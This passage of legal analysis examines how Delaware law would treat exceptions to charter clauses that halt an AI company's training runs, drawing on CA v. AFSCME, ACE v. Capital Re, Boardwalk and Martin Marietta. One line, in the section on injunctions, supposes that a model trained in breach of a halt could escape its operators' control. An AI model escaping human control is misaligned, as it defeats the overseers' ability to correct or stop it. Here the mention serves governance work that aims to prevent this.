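In March 2008 the pension plan of AFSCME, a public employees' union, proposed a bylaw for the software company CA. It would have required CA to pay a stockholder's reasonable election expenses if the stockholder contested fewer than half of the board seats up for election and won at least one. CA told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it planned to leave the proposal out of its voting materials. Each side sent the SEC an opinion from a Delaware law firm, and the opinions conflicted, so the SEC put the question to the Delaware Supreme Court, which it had never done before.

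Justice Jacobs, writing for the court, held that stockholders could propose such a bylaw but that this one would be unlawful. Because the SEC's question was abstract, the court needed to find only one situation in which obeying the bylaw would breach the directors' duty. If a competitor's allies won a board seat in order to pass on company secrets, the directors' duty might require them to refuse the payment that the bylaw mandated. The bylaw let the board decide which expenses were reasonable, but to be lawful it also had to let the board pay nothing when fiduciary duty required that.

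AFSCME argued that the directors had no duty left to breach because the bylaw took the decision away from them. The court called this argument "more semantical than substantive". A stop clause takes a decision away from directors in the same way, so it would be vulnerable to the same objection if the ruling covered charters.

The Delaware Supreme Court made clear that it did not. The court explained in a footnote that the limit's source, the stockholders rather than the board, would matter only if they had put the limit in the charter. It ended its opinion by telling supporters of the bylaw that they could amend the charter or go to the legislature. AFSCME's losing argument is much stronger when the restriction is in a charter. Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets a charter reassign the board's "powers and duties", not only its powers. This supports the argument without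 settling it, because the section refers to duties under the statute, and fiduciary duties come largely from case law.

The Delaware legislature acted within a year of CA v. AFSCME. *An M&A Lawyer's Guide to the DGCL Amendments* (Tumas, Grossbauer and Reilly, 2009) reports that the new provisions on election expenses, and on stockholders' access to the company's own voting materials, drew most of the public attention. Section 113, in the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, now lets bylaws provide for reimbursement of election expenses on any lawful condition, and does not mention a fiduciary out. Because the section covers only election expenses, a bylaw that halted AI training would still face the objection in CA v. AFSCME. This is a strong reason to put a stop clause in the charter.

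### ACE v. Capital Re

In February 1999 the insurer ACE paid $75 million for 12.3% of Capital Re, a company that reinsured financial guarantees. A rating agency downgraded Capital Re the next month, and in June the two companies agreed to merge. Each Capital Re share would become 0.6 of an ACE share, then worth just over $17. The holders of another 33.5% of Capital Re's stock had agreed with ACE to vote for the merger unless Capital Re's board properly terminated it. With nearly 46% of the votes committed, only the board could realistically stop the deal.

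The merger agreement barred the board from talking to another bidder, with a narrow exception for uninvited offers. The board first had to conclude in good faith that the offer was reasonably likely to prove superior, on its financial advisers' advice, and that duty required it to talk, "based on the written advice of its outside legal counsel". To terminate the agreement, the board then had to give ACE five business days to match the offer, and had to pay ACE $25 million.

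ACE's share price fell, and by 6 October the merger was worth less than $10 a share to Capital Re's stockholders. That day, one day before the vote, the Bermuda insurer XL Capital offered $12.50. Capital Re's board held an emergency meeting. Its outside lawyer, Michael Silver, advised in writing that talks with XL would be "consistent with" the directors' duties, but not that those duties required the talks. He told the directors orally that if they thought XL's offer was likely to prove superior, they could properly conclude that duty required them to consider it. He later explained that he could not call the talks required until the directors had made that business judgment.

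The directors made that determination and began talks with XL, which raised its offer to $13 and then $14. ACE sued on 21 October, asking the Court of Chancery to stop Capital Re from terminating the merger. ACE argued that the contract required written advice that talks were necessary, and that the board had never received such advice.

Four days later, in *ACE Limited v. Capital Re Corporation*, Vice Chancellor Strine (1999) refused the order. He thought the contract probably left the final judgment to the board. The directors had to base their conclusion on written advice, but they could reach it even if their lawyers equivocated.

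Strine then concluded that even if ACE had read the contract correctly, the restriction would probably be invalid, because it would be an "abdication" by the board of its duty to determine what its own duties required when its judgment mattered most. He also doubted that directors should be able to hide behind their lawyers.

ACE also argued that duty could never require the board to consider a higher bid. Directors must seek the best available price when they sell control of a company, but this merger did not transfer control. If ACE was right, no lawyer could have written the opinion the contract required, and the exception would never have applied. Strine rejected the argument partly because courts try to avoid interpretations that make a contract term meaningless. He also thought ACE had the law wrong, because directors still owe care and loyalty when control is not for sale.

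The likely harm also favored Capital Re. Capital Re said its stockholders stood to lose almost $125 million if XL withdrew, while ACE would collect its $25 million fee either way. The day after the ruling, ACE made a new offer designed to be worth $14 a share, and Capital Re's board accepted it.

Strine had only a few days to reach his conclusions and called them tentative. His view that the board could make the final decision rests heavily on the phrase "in good faith", so it should also apply to a stop clause with similar wording. His view that the stricter reading was invalid applies less well. He relied on section 141(a), which, as he noted in a footnote, makes an exception for charters. He was also concerned with whether stockholders would have to exchange their shares for something less valuable, which he called an "ownership" issue. He contrasted this with "enterprise" issues such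 as what product to make, and a decision to stop training is much more like an enterprise issue.

### Whether the exception is empty or total

An argument much like ACE's claim that its exception never applied can be made about stop clauses. Suppose a drafter adds this sentence to paragraph 3 of the specimen: "Paragraph 2 does not apply to training that the directors' fiduciary duties require."

A stockholder who wants the halt to continue would start from the rule that directors have only the powers the charter leaves them, which is among the most secure points of Delaware law. Fiduciary duty governs how directors use those powers, so it cannot require them to use one they no longer have. This second step is also strong, but it is an inference from section 141(a) and the footnote in CA v. AFSCME, and no court has drawn it for a clause like this one. During a halt, fiduciary duty might require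 the directors to cut costs, apply for the Evaluator's certificate or ask the stockholders to amend the charter. It could not require them to train a model, so the added sentence would never apply.

The company would ask why anyone wrote the sentence if it has no effect. Judges prefer an interpretation that gives each part of a document some effect, as Strine did. But this is only a preference, and in ACE he had another meaning available because he disagreed with the buyer about what duty required. The stockholder could reply that cautious lawyers often write sentences that change nothing, and that this one merely confirms that the halt requires nothing unlawful. The company's argument is still reasonable, especially because the sentence appears under the heading "Exception".

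A judge who sides with the company must find some training that the exception allows, most obviously training that fiduciary duty would require if there were no halt. The directors would then consider what was best for the company as though the halt clause did not exist.

Even then, the exception might not cover everything. Under the business judgment rule, directors are presumed to have several acceptable choices in most cases, so their duty seldom requires any particular training run. A judge who decided independently what duty required might allow training only in an extreme case, such as when the company would otherwise collapse. The exception covers almost everything when the board decides what its duty requires and the judge reviews only whether it acted in good faith. Wording like that in ACE has this effect, and a judge might reach the same result without such wording by deferring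 to the directors, as Laster did in ThoughtWorks.

If the sentence does not mention the board's view, the exception will most likely be a narrow one for emergencies. If it adds "as the board determines in good faith", the halt will probably last only as long as the directors want it to. Paragraph 4, which has the Evaluator decide, would not help much, because a body that tests AI models has no special knowledge of directors' duties to stockholders.

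### "Required by", "inconsistent with" and "reasonably likely"

Silver's letter shows how much the wording of the exception matters. An exception for training "consistent with" the directors' duties would cover nearly every run, because almost any decision by honest, informed directors meets that standard. "Required by" is much stricter, since it applies only if the directors would breach their duty by not training.

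Drafters also use "inconsistent with", as in "unless complying with the halt would be inconsistent with the directors' fiduciary duties". Logically this is close to "required by", since directors have a duty to end a halt that breaches their duties. In practice it is looser, partly because the test applies to the halt as a whole, so a board that meets it for one urgent training run could claim to be free of the halt altogether. People also often call two things inconsistent when they are only in tension. A director who sees the halt costing stockholders money every week could sincerely call it inconsistent with the board's duties.

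"Reasonably likely to be inconsistent with" is looser still, because the directors no longer have to conclude that the halt breaches their duty. If their lawyer sees a 40% chance that a court would find a breach, that does not satisfy "required by" or "inconsistent with", but it may well satisfy "reasonably likely". The merger agreement in ACE used the same phrase for a different question, whether XL's offer would prove superior. It made sense there because nobody can know how negotiations will end until they have begun. With a stop clause, the uncertainty would come mostly from the law. No court has ruled on such a clause, so a careful lawyer will nearly always see some chance that obeying it is a breach, which would make the exception easier to trigger.

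An even vaguer exception appears in OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General, which makes the company's promise to keep its headquarters in California "subject to" the boards' fiduciary duties. That wording doesn't specify how serious a conflict must be or who decides whether one exists. If OpenAI wanted to leave, it would have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice. The safety commitments in the same document have no such exception, so whoever negotiated them knew how to write one and left it out.

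### What the directors' duty contains

Fiduciary duty differs between companies. In an ordinary corporation, the stockholders' financial interests come first, and halting a training run nearly always costs money in the short term, so a board that wants to resume can argue that its duty requires it. But halting may save the company from enormous liability, and a judge would normally treat the choice as a business decision. An exception for fiduciary duty would therefore rarely apply if it were strict, though a loose one would let the directors resume whenever they thought the halt was costing too much.

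Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) meet their balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and some sensible person would approve of it. Many sensible people would approve of obeying a halt after an alarming test result, so the duty will almost never require a PBC to resume training. An exception for training "required by" fiduciary duty is therefore narrower for a PBC than for an ordinary corporation.

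The same leniency helps the company if the board decides whether duty requires training. A resolution that it does is arguably a decision about the balance, and the company would argue that the resolution stands as long as some sensible person would approve it. A stockholder could answer that section 365 settles whether directors have done their duty, not whether an exception in the charter applies. The stockholder's argument seems better, but no court has considered it.

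An exception that refers to the balancing duty could also make it harder to sue. The Delaware Code lets stockholders enforce that duty only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A suit to enforce a stop clause should not have to meet this threshold, because it concerns a different part of the charter, but the company can argue that the threshold applies if the outcome depends on how the directors balanced their obligations. A pension fund would meet it easily, but most individual stockholders would not. People whom the model might endanger could not sue on this ground, because section 365 gives them no claim based on their interest in the public benefit.

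OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. Resuming a dangerous training run is surely a safety issue, so they could not justify using the exception by citing a duty to protect stockholders' money, even if the share price were collapsing. They could still argue that their duty required the run because a less careful rival might otherwise reach AGI first.

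### When a rival overtakes the halted company

Suppose a listed PBC has adopted the specimen with an added exception, under which the halt does not apply if "the board determines in good faith that complying with it is reasonably likely to be inconsistent with the directors' fiduciary duties". The Evaluator certifies the trigger in March. In June a competitor with no stop clause releases a clearly better model. By September the halted company has lost a third of its largest customers and half its market value. Investors who own 12% of the stock write to the board demanding that it resume training. They add, correctly, that the halt has not made the competitor's model safer.

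Such pressure is easy to foresee. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. A company that had published such a claim could cite its prospectus as evidence that a halt was ruining it.

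The directors might not see a conflict between profit and the public benefit. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the founders as believing that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Directors who share this belief could conclude that resuming training serves every interest they have to balance.

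The board of the halted company spends two days hearing from its bankers, lawyers and safety staff. It records that the stockholders are suffering heavy losses and that the public would be safer with a careful company in the lead. It then resolves that the halt is reasonably likely to be inconsistent with its duties and restarts training, although the Evaluator still has not certified that the company can control its model. A stockholder who sues must show that the directors did not believe what they resolved. They probably did believe it, and they may have been right about the competitor, so the suit would very likely fail.

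If the exception covered only "training that the directors' fiduciary duties require", with no mention of the board's view, the company would have a much weaker case. A judge would probably find that those duties did not require the run, because the company is still solvent, can sell its existing models, and can apply for the Evaluator's certificate or propose a charter amendment.

Without an exception for fiduciary duty, the board could tell the investors in a short letter that the charter forbids the training and that only an amendment can change that. Directors under heavy pressure might welcome having this answer. A fiduciary out takes it away, because the investors can then threaten to sue the directors for not invoking the exception. The directors would probably win under the business judgment rule, but they would have been exposed to the claim by an exception meant to protect them.

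Investors can also try to replace the board. That would be difficult at Anthropic because, according to its prospectus, the Anthropic trust elects a majority of the directors, and a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. At a company with ordinary voting rights, dissatisfied investors could elect directors who already believed the halt was a mistake. The new directors could use the exception in good faith at their first meeting, even if nothing about the model had changed.

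### The case for a fiduciary out, and the reply

Nobody can list in advance every way a halt might do harm. Suppose a competitor buys the Evaluator during a halt and refuses to certify anything. Under the specimen, the halt would continue indefinitely. A listed company may need months to hold a vote on a charter amendment, and its stockholders may not approve it. A fiduciary out would let the directors respond at once. The court in CA v. AFSCME imagined a similar danger, in which a competitor's allies exploited a mandatory rule.

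A fiduciary out might also keep the clause lawful. Section 102(b)(1) permits limits on directors only if they are not "contrary to the laws of this State". A judge who saw a halt destroying a company might look for a law that the halt violates, and would find Delaware decisions that treat fiduciary duty as something no contract or bylaw can remove. Supporters of an out can reasonably argue that a weak halt is better than a strict one that a court strikes down in the first crisis.

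A charter clause could be held invalid, but the risk is lower than for a merger agreement or a bylaw. The court in CA v. AFSCME directed the union to the charter. Section 102(d) of the Delaware Code also lets charter provisions depend on outside facts, including "a determination or action by any person or body", if the charter explains clearly how those facts operate. Strine's complaint about abdication has less force against a charter that relies on the Evaluator's certificate in this way.

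The Delaware Supreme Court's January 2026 ruling in Moelis gives stop clauses some indirect support. The Court of Chancery had struck down parts of an agreement between an investment bank and its founder that restricted the bank's board. The Supreme Court reversed because the challenge came too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* notes that the court did not decide whether the restrictions violated section 141(a). Delay is a defence only if a term is "voidable" and not "void". O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, say this depends on whether the company had any lawful means of doing what it did. A stockholder who accepts a stop clause for years and challenges its validity only when a halt begins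 might therefore be too late, although Moelis concerned a contract and not a charter.

None of these authorities involved a ban on a company's main activity, so a cautious drafter may still want some protection. The charter could include an exception that takes effect only if a court holds, in a final judgment, that the halt would be invalid without it. Until then the halt would apply in full, and the company could not avoid it by predicting how a court might rule. Directors do not need an exception to protect their own money, since section 102(b)(7) already lets a charter free them from damages for carelessness.

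A fiduciary out has one advantage over any list of specific exceptions, which is that it can cover harms nobody foresaw. A charter can provide for a successor if a competitor buys the Evaluator, but eventually something will go wrong that the charter didn't anticipate. But wording broad enough to cover unforeseen harms also covers a competitor's product launch, which is far more common than the capture of an evaluator.

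A drafter who still wants an exception should limit it to training that fiduciary duty "requires" and make the company obtain a ruling from the Court of Chancery before it trains. Section 111 gives the court jurisdiction to interpret charters. Delaware courts can rule quickly, which should answer directors who object that a lawsuit is too slow for an emergency. Strine ruled four days after ACE sued, and the Delaware Supreme Court answered the SEC eight days after hearing argument.

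## Exceptions that turn on a lawyer's opinion

Going to court before each use of an exception is slow and public, so many companies would rather ask a lawyer. A drafter may therefore let an exception apply only if the company has an opinion of counsel, a signed letter stating a law firm's conclusion on a legal question. The lawyer's hedged letter in ACE v. Capital Re was advice of this kind.

How much the letter adds depends on its place in the sentence. Suppose a drafter deletes paragraph 4 of the specimen, so that the Evaluator no longer decides, and rewrites paragraph 3 in one of two ways:

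1. "Paragraph 2 does not apply to training necessary to repair a security flaw, if counsel has also given an opinion that the training is necessary."
2. "Paragraph 2 does not apply to training that is necessary, in the opinion of counsel acceptable to the board, to repair a security flaw."

If a clause allows necessary training "if counsel has also given an opinion", the company needs both the opinion and a real necessity, and a stockholder can still prove that the run was unnecessary. If the clause instead allows training that is necessary "in the opinion of counsel", the opinion is enough, even if the lawyer is honestly mistaken. This second wording is therefore looser than a bare "training necessary to repair a security flaw", although it looks more demanding.

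### How a company can shape the answer

The company picks the law firm, and if one firm refuses, it can try another. It also supplies the facts, since few lawyers can judge for themselves how much retraining a flaw needs. The company words the question too, so its general counsel might ask, "Assuming that only a run of 10^26 operations can fix this flaw, is the run necessary?" Even a careful lawyer could sign a letter answering yes, because the question already assumes that no smaller run would work.

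*The Latest Bandera Decision* (2026), a bar committee's note for lawyers who write opinion letters, warns that clients may press them to give an opinion or to withhold one. If a halt began only when counsel advised that the trigger had occurred, the company would have a strong incentive to hire a firm that was reluctant to give that advice.

### The Boardwalk buyout

The longest Delaware dispute over such a condition concerns gas pipelines. Justice Traynor (2025), in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*, traces it to 2005, when the conglomerate Loews put its pipelines into a partnership called Boardwalk and sold units in it to the public. Loews kept control through the general partner, the entity that ran the business. A partnership was attractive because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which sets the maximum rates pipelines may charge, let partnerships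 include an income tax allowance in their costs.

Loews wanted a way to buy out the other investors if FERC changed that policy. The partnership agreement allowed a buyout if the general partner received an opinion of counsel that Boardwalk's tax status had, or was reasonably likely to have, a "material adverse effect on the maximum applicable rate". The agreement required the opinion to be in writing and "acceptable to the general partner".

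In March 2018 FERC proposed to end the allowance. Boardwalk's vice president for rates concluded that the change would do its pipelines little harm, partly because many customers paid negotiated rates instead of the maximum. FERC had also not decided how to treat taxes that pipelines had deferred, and nobody could work out the effect on rates until it did.

Loews asked Michael Rosenwasser of the law firm Baker Botts whether he could give the opinion. He had drafted the buyout right in 2005, while at another firm. According to *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (Laster, 2024), an earlier ruling in the same case, Boardwalk's managers had drafted a press release saying that FERC's proposal would not materially affect the company's rates. Loews changed "rates" to "revenues", and Baker Botts then advised that the release would not prevent the opinion. A FERC specialist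 at the firm emailed that the proposal was not final and would not affect Boardwalk's rates. Four minutes later, Loews's general counsel asked for a call, and Rosenwasser told him "we're already there".

Rosenwasser reasoned that removing the tax allowance would lower a pipeline's rates, because the allowance was one of the costs on which those rates depend. But FERC changes a pipeline's maximum rate only after a contested proceeding covering all its costs, and Baker Botts's own expert thought such a proceeding unlikely. The Boardwalk executive who supplied the figures wrote that his analysis would "get us where we need to go".

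Some Baker Botts partners had doubts, and Loews brought in another firm, Skadden, to advise whether the general partner could accept the opinion. Skadden advised only that accepting it "would be within the reasonable judgment" of the Loews subsidiary that made the decision, and declined to say whether the effect on rates was material.

Baker Botts signed its opinion letter on 29 June 2018, assuming that FERC would not amend its policy and that every customer paid the maximum rate. On 18 July, Boardwalk's general partner bought the publicly held units for about $1.5 billion. Hours later, FERC issued its final rules, which treated the deferred taxes favourably enough that Boardwalk's maximum rates did not suffer.

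### Whether the condition was met

After a four-day trial, Laster ruled in November 2021 that the Baker Botts lawyers had contrived their opinion to reach the result Loews wanted and had not given it in good faith. The general partner had no right to buy without a genuine opinion, so it had broken the agreement. Laster awarded the investors almost $690 million.

He found a second breach. The agreement didn't say who within the general partner's chain of companies had to accept the opinion. It could have been a board on which four of the eight directors were independent, or the subsidiary that Loews owned outright. Laster resolved the doubt in the investors' favour and read the agreement as requiring the board's acceptance, but the subsidiary had made the decision.

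The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in 2022, holding that the subsidiary was the right entity to make the decision and had reasonably relied on Skadden's advice. Under the partnership agreement, a general partner that relied on professional advice was "conclusively presumed" to have acted in good faith, and it owed damages only for bad faith, fraud or wilful misconduct, so the general partner owed nothing. The court did not decide whether Baker Botts had given its opinion honestly.

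Laster still had to decide the investors' other claims, mainly that Loews had wrongly caused the general partner to break the agreement. That claim could succeed only if there had been a breach. In September 2024 he concluded, with evident uncertainty, that the Supreme Court must have meant there was none, and he dismissed the case.

In December 2025 the Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that he had misread its 2022 ruling. Traynor wrote for the majority that the 2022 ruling was about damages and had left the question of breach open. The majority then decided that question, holding that the general partner needed an opinion the lawyers had given in good faith, and that an acceptable one was not enough. Traynor took the test from Williams v. Energy Transfer, a 2016 case in which a buyer escaped a merger it regretted after its own lawyers concluded that they could not give a required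 tax opinion. Under that test, lawyers must apply their own independent expertise to the facts. Loews argued that Skadden's approval made the honesty of the first letter irrelevant, which Traynor called "an unacceptable end run" around Williams. He wrote that the investors' protection would be "toothless" if a bad-faith opinion could trigger the buyout whenever a second firm called it acceptable.

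Justices LeGrow and Valihura dissented. They agreed that the opinion and its acceptance were separate conditions, but thought Laster had substituted his own interpretation of the buyout right for the lawyers'. They said that, with proper deference to Baker Botts, the record was "far from perfect" but did not show bad faith.

All five justices were therefore asking about the lawyers' state of mind. This limits how much the decision could help a stockholder in an AI company, because lawyers who sincerely believe their opinion satisfy the test even if a judge would have reached the opposite conclusion. The investors also had unusually good evidence. One Baker Botts partner's notes read "no effect–screw min", which the majority thought could reasonably mean "screw minority", and Laster had repeatedly found Rosenwasser's testimony unreliable. A more discreet law firm could write an equally strained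 opinion and leave much less evidence.

### Whether anyone pays

The general partner broke the agreement but owes the investors no damages. The investors also sought other remedies, such as disgorgement (giving up a wrongful gain), but the majority held that the agreement's protection covered those too. The claim against Loews for causing the breach remains, and the court sent it back for a new decision. *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (2026), a short order the Delaware Supreme Court issued in January, also revived a claim that the buyout had unjustly enriched Loews.

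Loews rejects the ruling. In *Loews Corporation Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Remarks*, its chief executive, Tisch (2026), told shareholders that the majority "got it wrong" and that the 2021 award with interest could now exceed $1.2 billion. He expected nothing material to happen before the end of the year. He also argued that the lawyers had been proved right, since almost every competitor has abandoned the partnership structure. That is some evidence that FERC's policy made partnerships less attractive. But the agreement required an opinion on the effect on Boardwalk's maximum rates, and a lucky guess about those rates would not have made the opinion honest when Baker Botts signed it.

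### Why an injunction matters more to a stop clause

Suppose an AI company's charter has an exception with the wording "in the opinion of counsel acceptable to the board". During a halt, the company obtains a letter as strained as Baker Botts's and starts a three-month training run. On the majority's reasoning, the exception does not apply because the lawyers did not believe what they wrote. The company has therefore breached its charter, even if a second firm told the directors they could accept the letter.

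Damages would do little to enforce the charter. Boardwalk's investors could claim a loss based on the price they received for their units, but a forbidden training run may raise the company's share price, leaving stockholders with no loss to claim. Most of the people the model endangers are not stockholders. A stockholder who wants the charter obeyed therefore needs an injunction, a court order to stop the run.

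The rules that protected Boardwalk's general partner should not prevent an order to stop training. They covered "monetary damages", and such an order is not damages even if it costs the company a billion dollars. The Court of Chancery can also act before a full trial. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that in 2026 the court barred the internet company Cloudflare from restructuring its stock to preserve its founders' control. The stockholders only had to show a reasonable chance of proving that a special committee had acted to appease the founders. A stockholder with emails like those in Boardwalk might meet a similar standard within weeks.

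Delaware courts will also make a company continue something it no longer wants to do. According to Law360's *Verisk Must Pursue $2.35B AccuLynx Deal, Del. Court Says*, the state's Supreme Court left the data company Verisk obliged to keep seeking antitrust clearance for an acquisition it had improperly abandoned. An order to leave processors idle is easier to supervise than that.

The stockholder's main difficulty is that a court may rule too late. The Boardwalk buyout closed nineteen days after Baker Botts signed its opinion letter, and the final ruling on breach came more than seven years later. A court could forbid the company to use a model trained in breach of a halt, but by then the model might already have escaped its operators' control. The clause should therefore require the company to disclose the lawyer's opinion letter before the training run starts, early enough for someone to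 sue.

### Partnerships and corporations

Boardwalk's agreement could make reliance on advice conclusive proof of good faith because Boardwalk was a partnership. A similar charter clause for directors would face the objection that defeated CCSB's "conclusive and binding" clause.

Directors of a corporation look instead to sections 141(e) and 102(b)(7) for protection. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on staff, or on outside advisers if the company chose the adviser with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the adviser's competence. A stockholder can defeat this protection by showing that the directors knew the lawyer's letter was contrived. Under section 102(b)(7), a charter can also protect directors from damages, but not for bad faith or a knowing violation of law. Traynor noted in a footnote that the court had earlier applied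 this protection to all money claims, including equitable ones.

Directors who honestly trusted a bad letter would thus probably pay nothing, much like Boardwalk's general partner. They might argue that if the statute fully protects them, the training must have been lawful. A good answer is that the majority treated the general partner's breach and its liability as separate questions. No court has yet applied that reasoning to a charter, but it should apply because it rests on ordinary contract interpretation, which Delaware courts also use to read charters.

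### Wordings that make the condition stronger

The drafter should first write the exception to require both the underlying fact and the lawyer's opinion letter, as in "if counsel has also given an opinion". A lawyer's honest mistake about that fact then cannot end the halt.

The clause should also not let the company choose the lawyer. Rosenwasser was interpreting a provision he had drafted for the same client, and Laster found that this gave him a personal incentive to make it work. A charter could have the Evaluator choose a firm that has not worked for the company in the past five years and did not help draft the clause. The clause should drop the words "acceptable to the board", which let the company reject an unwelcome letter and order another. If the company has already asked other firms, it should have to disclose what they said.

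The opinion letter should give reasons. Baker Botts stated its conclusion on a difficult point of Delaware law without citing a case or a statute. *The Latest Bandera Decision* stresses that an opinion must be "fair and objective", and a charter can let a judge check this by requiring the lawyer to set out the strongest arguments against the conclusion. This requirement also makes it harder for a firm to sign a letter it does not believe.

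The letter should list every fact the lawyer relies on, with its source. The charter should forbid assumptions that the lawyer has reason to doubt, and any assumption that answers the question the lawyer was asked. On the day Baker Botts sent Loews its preliminary opinion, Boardwalk told FERC in public comments that it could not yet assess how the proposal would affect its costs. If the letter had been required to list contrary statements by the client, it would have included that comment. In an AI company, the technical facts should come from the Evaluator, because the engineers who want to finish the training run are unreliable judges of whether a smaller one would be enough.

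Finally, the lawyer should have to say that the company "must" train, not only that it "may." Skadden gave the permissive kind of advice, telling the decider what would be reasonable to accept without addressing the hard question. Almost any respectable firm can write that the directors may reasonably treat a training run as a repair, but far fewer will write that the flaw cannot be repaired without it. Most would prefer to leave that technical question to the Evaluator. A lawyer's opinion is more useful when the exception depends on law, such as when the company says a government order obliges it to keep training.

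## Exceptions for compliance with law and government orders

A charter cannot authorise a company to break the law. Delaware allows corporations to pursue only lawful business, and a valid federal statute overrides a charter, which rests on state law. If an official with the legal power to do so ordered an AI company to train a model during a halt, the company would have to obey, even though the specimen clause has no exception for government orders.

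A drafter may still want to add a sentence to paragraph 3, such as "Paragraph 2 does not apply to training required by applicable law." This would assure directors that obeying an order does not breach the charter, and would avoid a court dispute over which law prevails. The sentence changes almost nothing when an order plainly binds the company, but it matters when the company says the law requires some training and a stockholder disagrees.

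A company can obey a government order to cease training, withdraw a model or restrict its users without breaching a charter clause that halts training. Only an order to continue training conflicts with the clause. Such orders are likely to be rare, so a company that badly wants to train during a halt may be tempted to create its own legal duty to continue.

### Martin Marietta v. Vulcan

The best-known Delaware case on self-created legal duties concerns the two largest American suppliers of crushed rock for roads and buildings. *Martin Marietta Materials, Inc. v. Vulcan Materials Co*, by the law firm Potter Anderson, describes the trial ruling. Vulcan, the larger company, had proposed a deal several times, and in 2010 Martin Marietta got a new chief executive who was willing to talk. He was nervous because another company had recently attempted a hostile takeover of Martin Marietta after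 joint venture talks failed, so he insisted on confidentiality agreements, and Martin Marietta negotiated to make them stricter.

The main agreement let each company use the other's information only for "evaluating a Transaction" between them. It also forbade them to reveal that they were in talks, "other than as legally required". If a company received an outside demand for confidential information, such as a subpoena or a civil investigative demand, it could disclose the information only after notifying the other company and giving it a chance to respond. The courts called these steps the "Notice and Vetting Process".

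Vulcan lost interest and ended the talks in June 2011. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Delays Martin Marietta’s Takeover Attempt of Vulcan Materials* (2012) reports that in December Martin Marietta took a $5.5 billion bid directly to Vulcan's stockholders, offering half a Martin Marietta share for each of theirs, about 18% above recent market prices. Martin Marietta also nominated candidates for the four Vulcan board seats up for election.

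A company that makes such an offer has to file disclosures with the SEC. In its filings, Martin Marietta described the history of the secret talks and used Vulcan's confidential information. Martin Marietta argued that the SEC's rules required this. Vulcan replied that those rules applied only because Martin Marietta had chosen to make a hostile offer.

Strine, who had decided ACE v. Capital Re and by then headed the Court of Chancery, ruled for Vulcan in May 2012. He thought "legally required" could support either side's reading, so he looked at how the companies had negotiated the agreement. Martin Marietta had tightened it because it feared Vulcan would act without its consent. Strine concluded that the companies had meant "legally required" to cover outside demands such as a subpoena. As Simpson Thacher puts it, the exception did not let Martin Marietta "unilaterally create a legal disclosure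 requirement" by launching a hostile offer. He also found that Martin Marietta would have lost even on its own reading, because it had disclosed more than the SEC's rules required, in a slanted account designed partly for public relations.

The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed, but for a different reason. Potter Anderson's *Martin Marietta Materials, Inc. v. Vulcan Materials Co*, a second note with the same title, explains that the justices rejected Strine's view that the agreement was ambiguous. They held that its text allowed a company to disclose the other's confidential information only in response to an outside demand, and only after notice and vetting. Nobody had made such a demand, and Martin Marietta had skipped the notice and vetting. In its own *Martin Marietta Materials, Inc. v. Vulcan Materials Co* (2012), the law firm Cahill also stresses the difference, noting that the Supreme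 Court relied entirely on the text and not on the negotiating history.

Neither court adopted a general rule that nobody can rely on a legal duty of its own making, though a stockholder in an AI company would like to cite the case for one. Strine based his conclusion on what these two companies had wanted from each other, and he said he was only enforcing their particular expectations. The Supreme Court did not need a general rule because the agreement expressly required an outside demand.

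A stop clause that says only "required by applicable law" does not mention an outside demand, and it may have no useful negotiating history, because most stockholders in a listed company took no part in drafting its charter. Without either support, a judge might still read "required" as Strine did, since that reading is sensible. But a drafter can make it more secure by limiting the exception to an order that a government body has addressed to the company and that the company did not seek.

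Drafters can also learn from the remedy. Strine barred Martin Marietta from pursuing the takeover for four months, which kept its candidates out of the election at Vulcan's June meeting. Martin Marietta had launched its offer about four months before the confidentiality agreement was due to expire, so the order gave Vulcan back roughly the time it had lost. Both courts relied on contract terms stating that money would not be an adequate remedy for a breach. A charter could say the same about forbidden training, and a judge might then be willing to extend a halt by the length of time the company had trained in breach of it.

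The courts also moved quickly. According to Delaware Litigation's *Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Decision to Delay Hostile Offer* (2012), the parties briefed the appeal in two weeks, and the Supreme Court affirmed on 31 May, the day it heard argument. It published its reasons in July. Even so, nearly five months passed between Martin Marietta's offer and the trial ruling, long enough to finish a three-month training run.

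### A supply contract signed during a halt

Suppose an AI company has adopted the specimen, including the exception for training "required by applicable law". The Evaluator certifies the trigger in March. In May the company signs a $900 million contract to supply a federal agency with a new model by December. The company can build the model only with a training run above the threshold of 10^25 operations. In June it starts the run and tells its stockholders that the law requires companies to keep their contracts.

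The company's argument is weaker than Martin Marietta's. A bidder that breaks the SEC's disclosure rules acts illegally, whereas a supplier that fails to deliver normally only has to compensate the customer. The law therefore requires the AI company to train the model or pay compensation, and the company faces that choice only because it signed the contract in May. Calling the training "required" also conflicts with the purpose of the halt, since any company could escape the halt by finding a customer.

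The case is harder if the company signed the contract two years before the trigger, because it was not trying to evade anything and the agency may urgently need the model. But the company can still pay for the breach, and the agency could have read the public charter before signing. An AI company with a stop clause should put a term in its supply contracts that excuses it from delivering new models during a halt, which avoids the conflict if the customer accepts it.

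A stockholder could still find it difficult to stop a contract with the government. Section 124 of Delaware's General Corporation Law keeps a contract valid even if the company had no power to make it. A stockholder can ask the court to set the contract aside and forbid the company to perform it, but only if everyone who signed the contract is a party to the lawsuit. The United States can usually refuse to be sued in a state court, so the company could argue that the judge has no power under section 124 to block the contract, even though the charter clearly prohibits the training.

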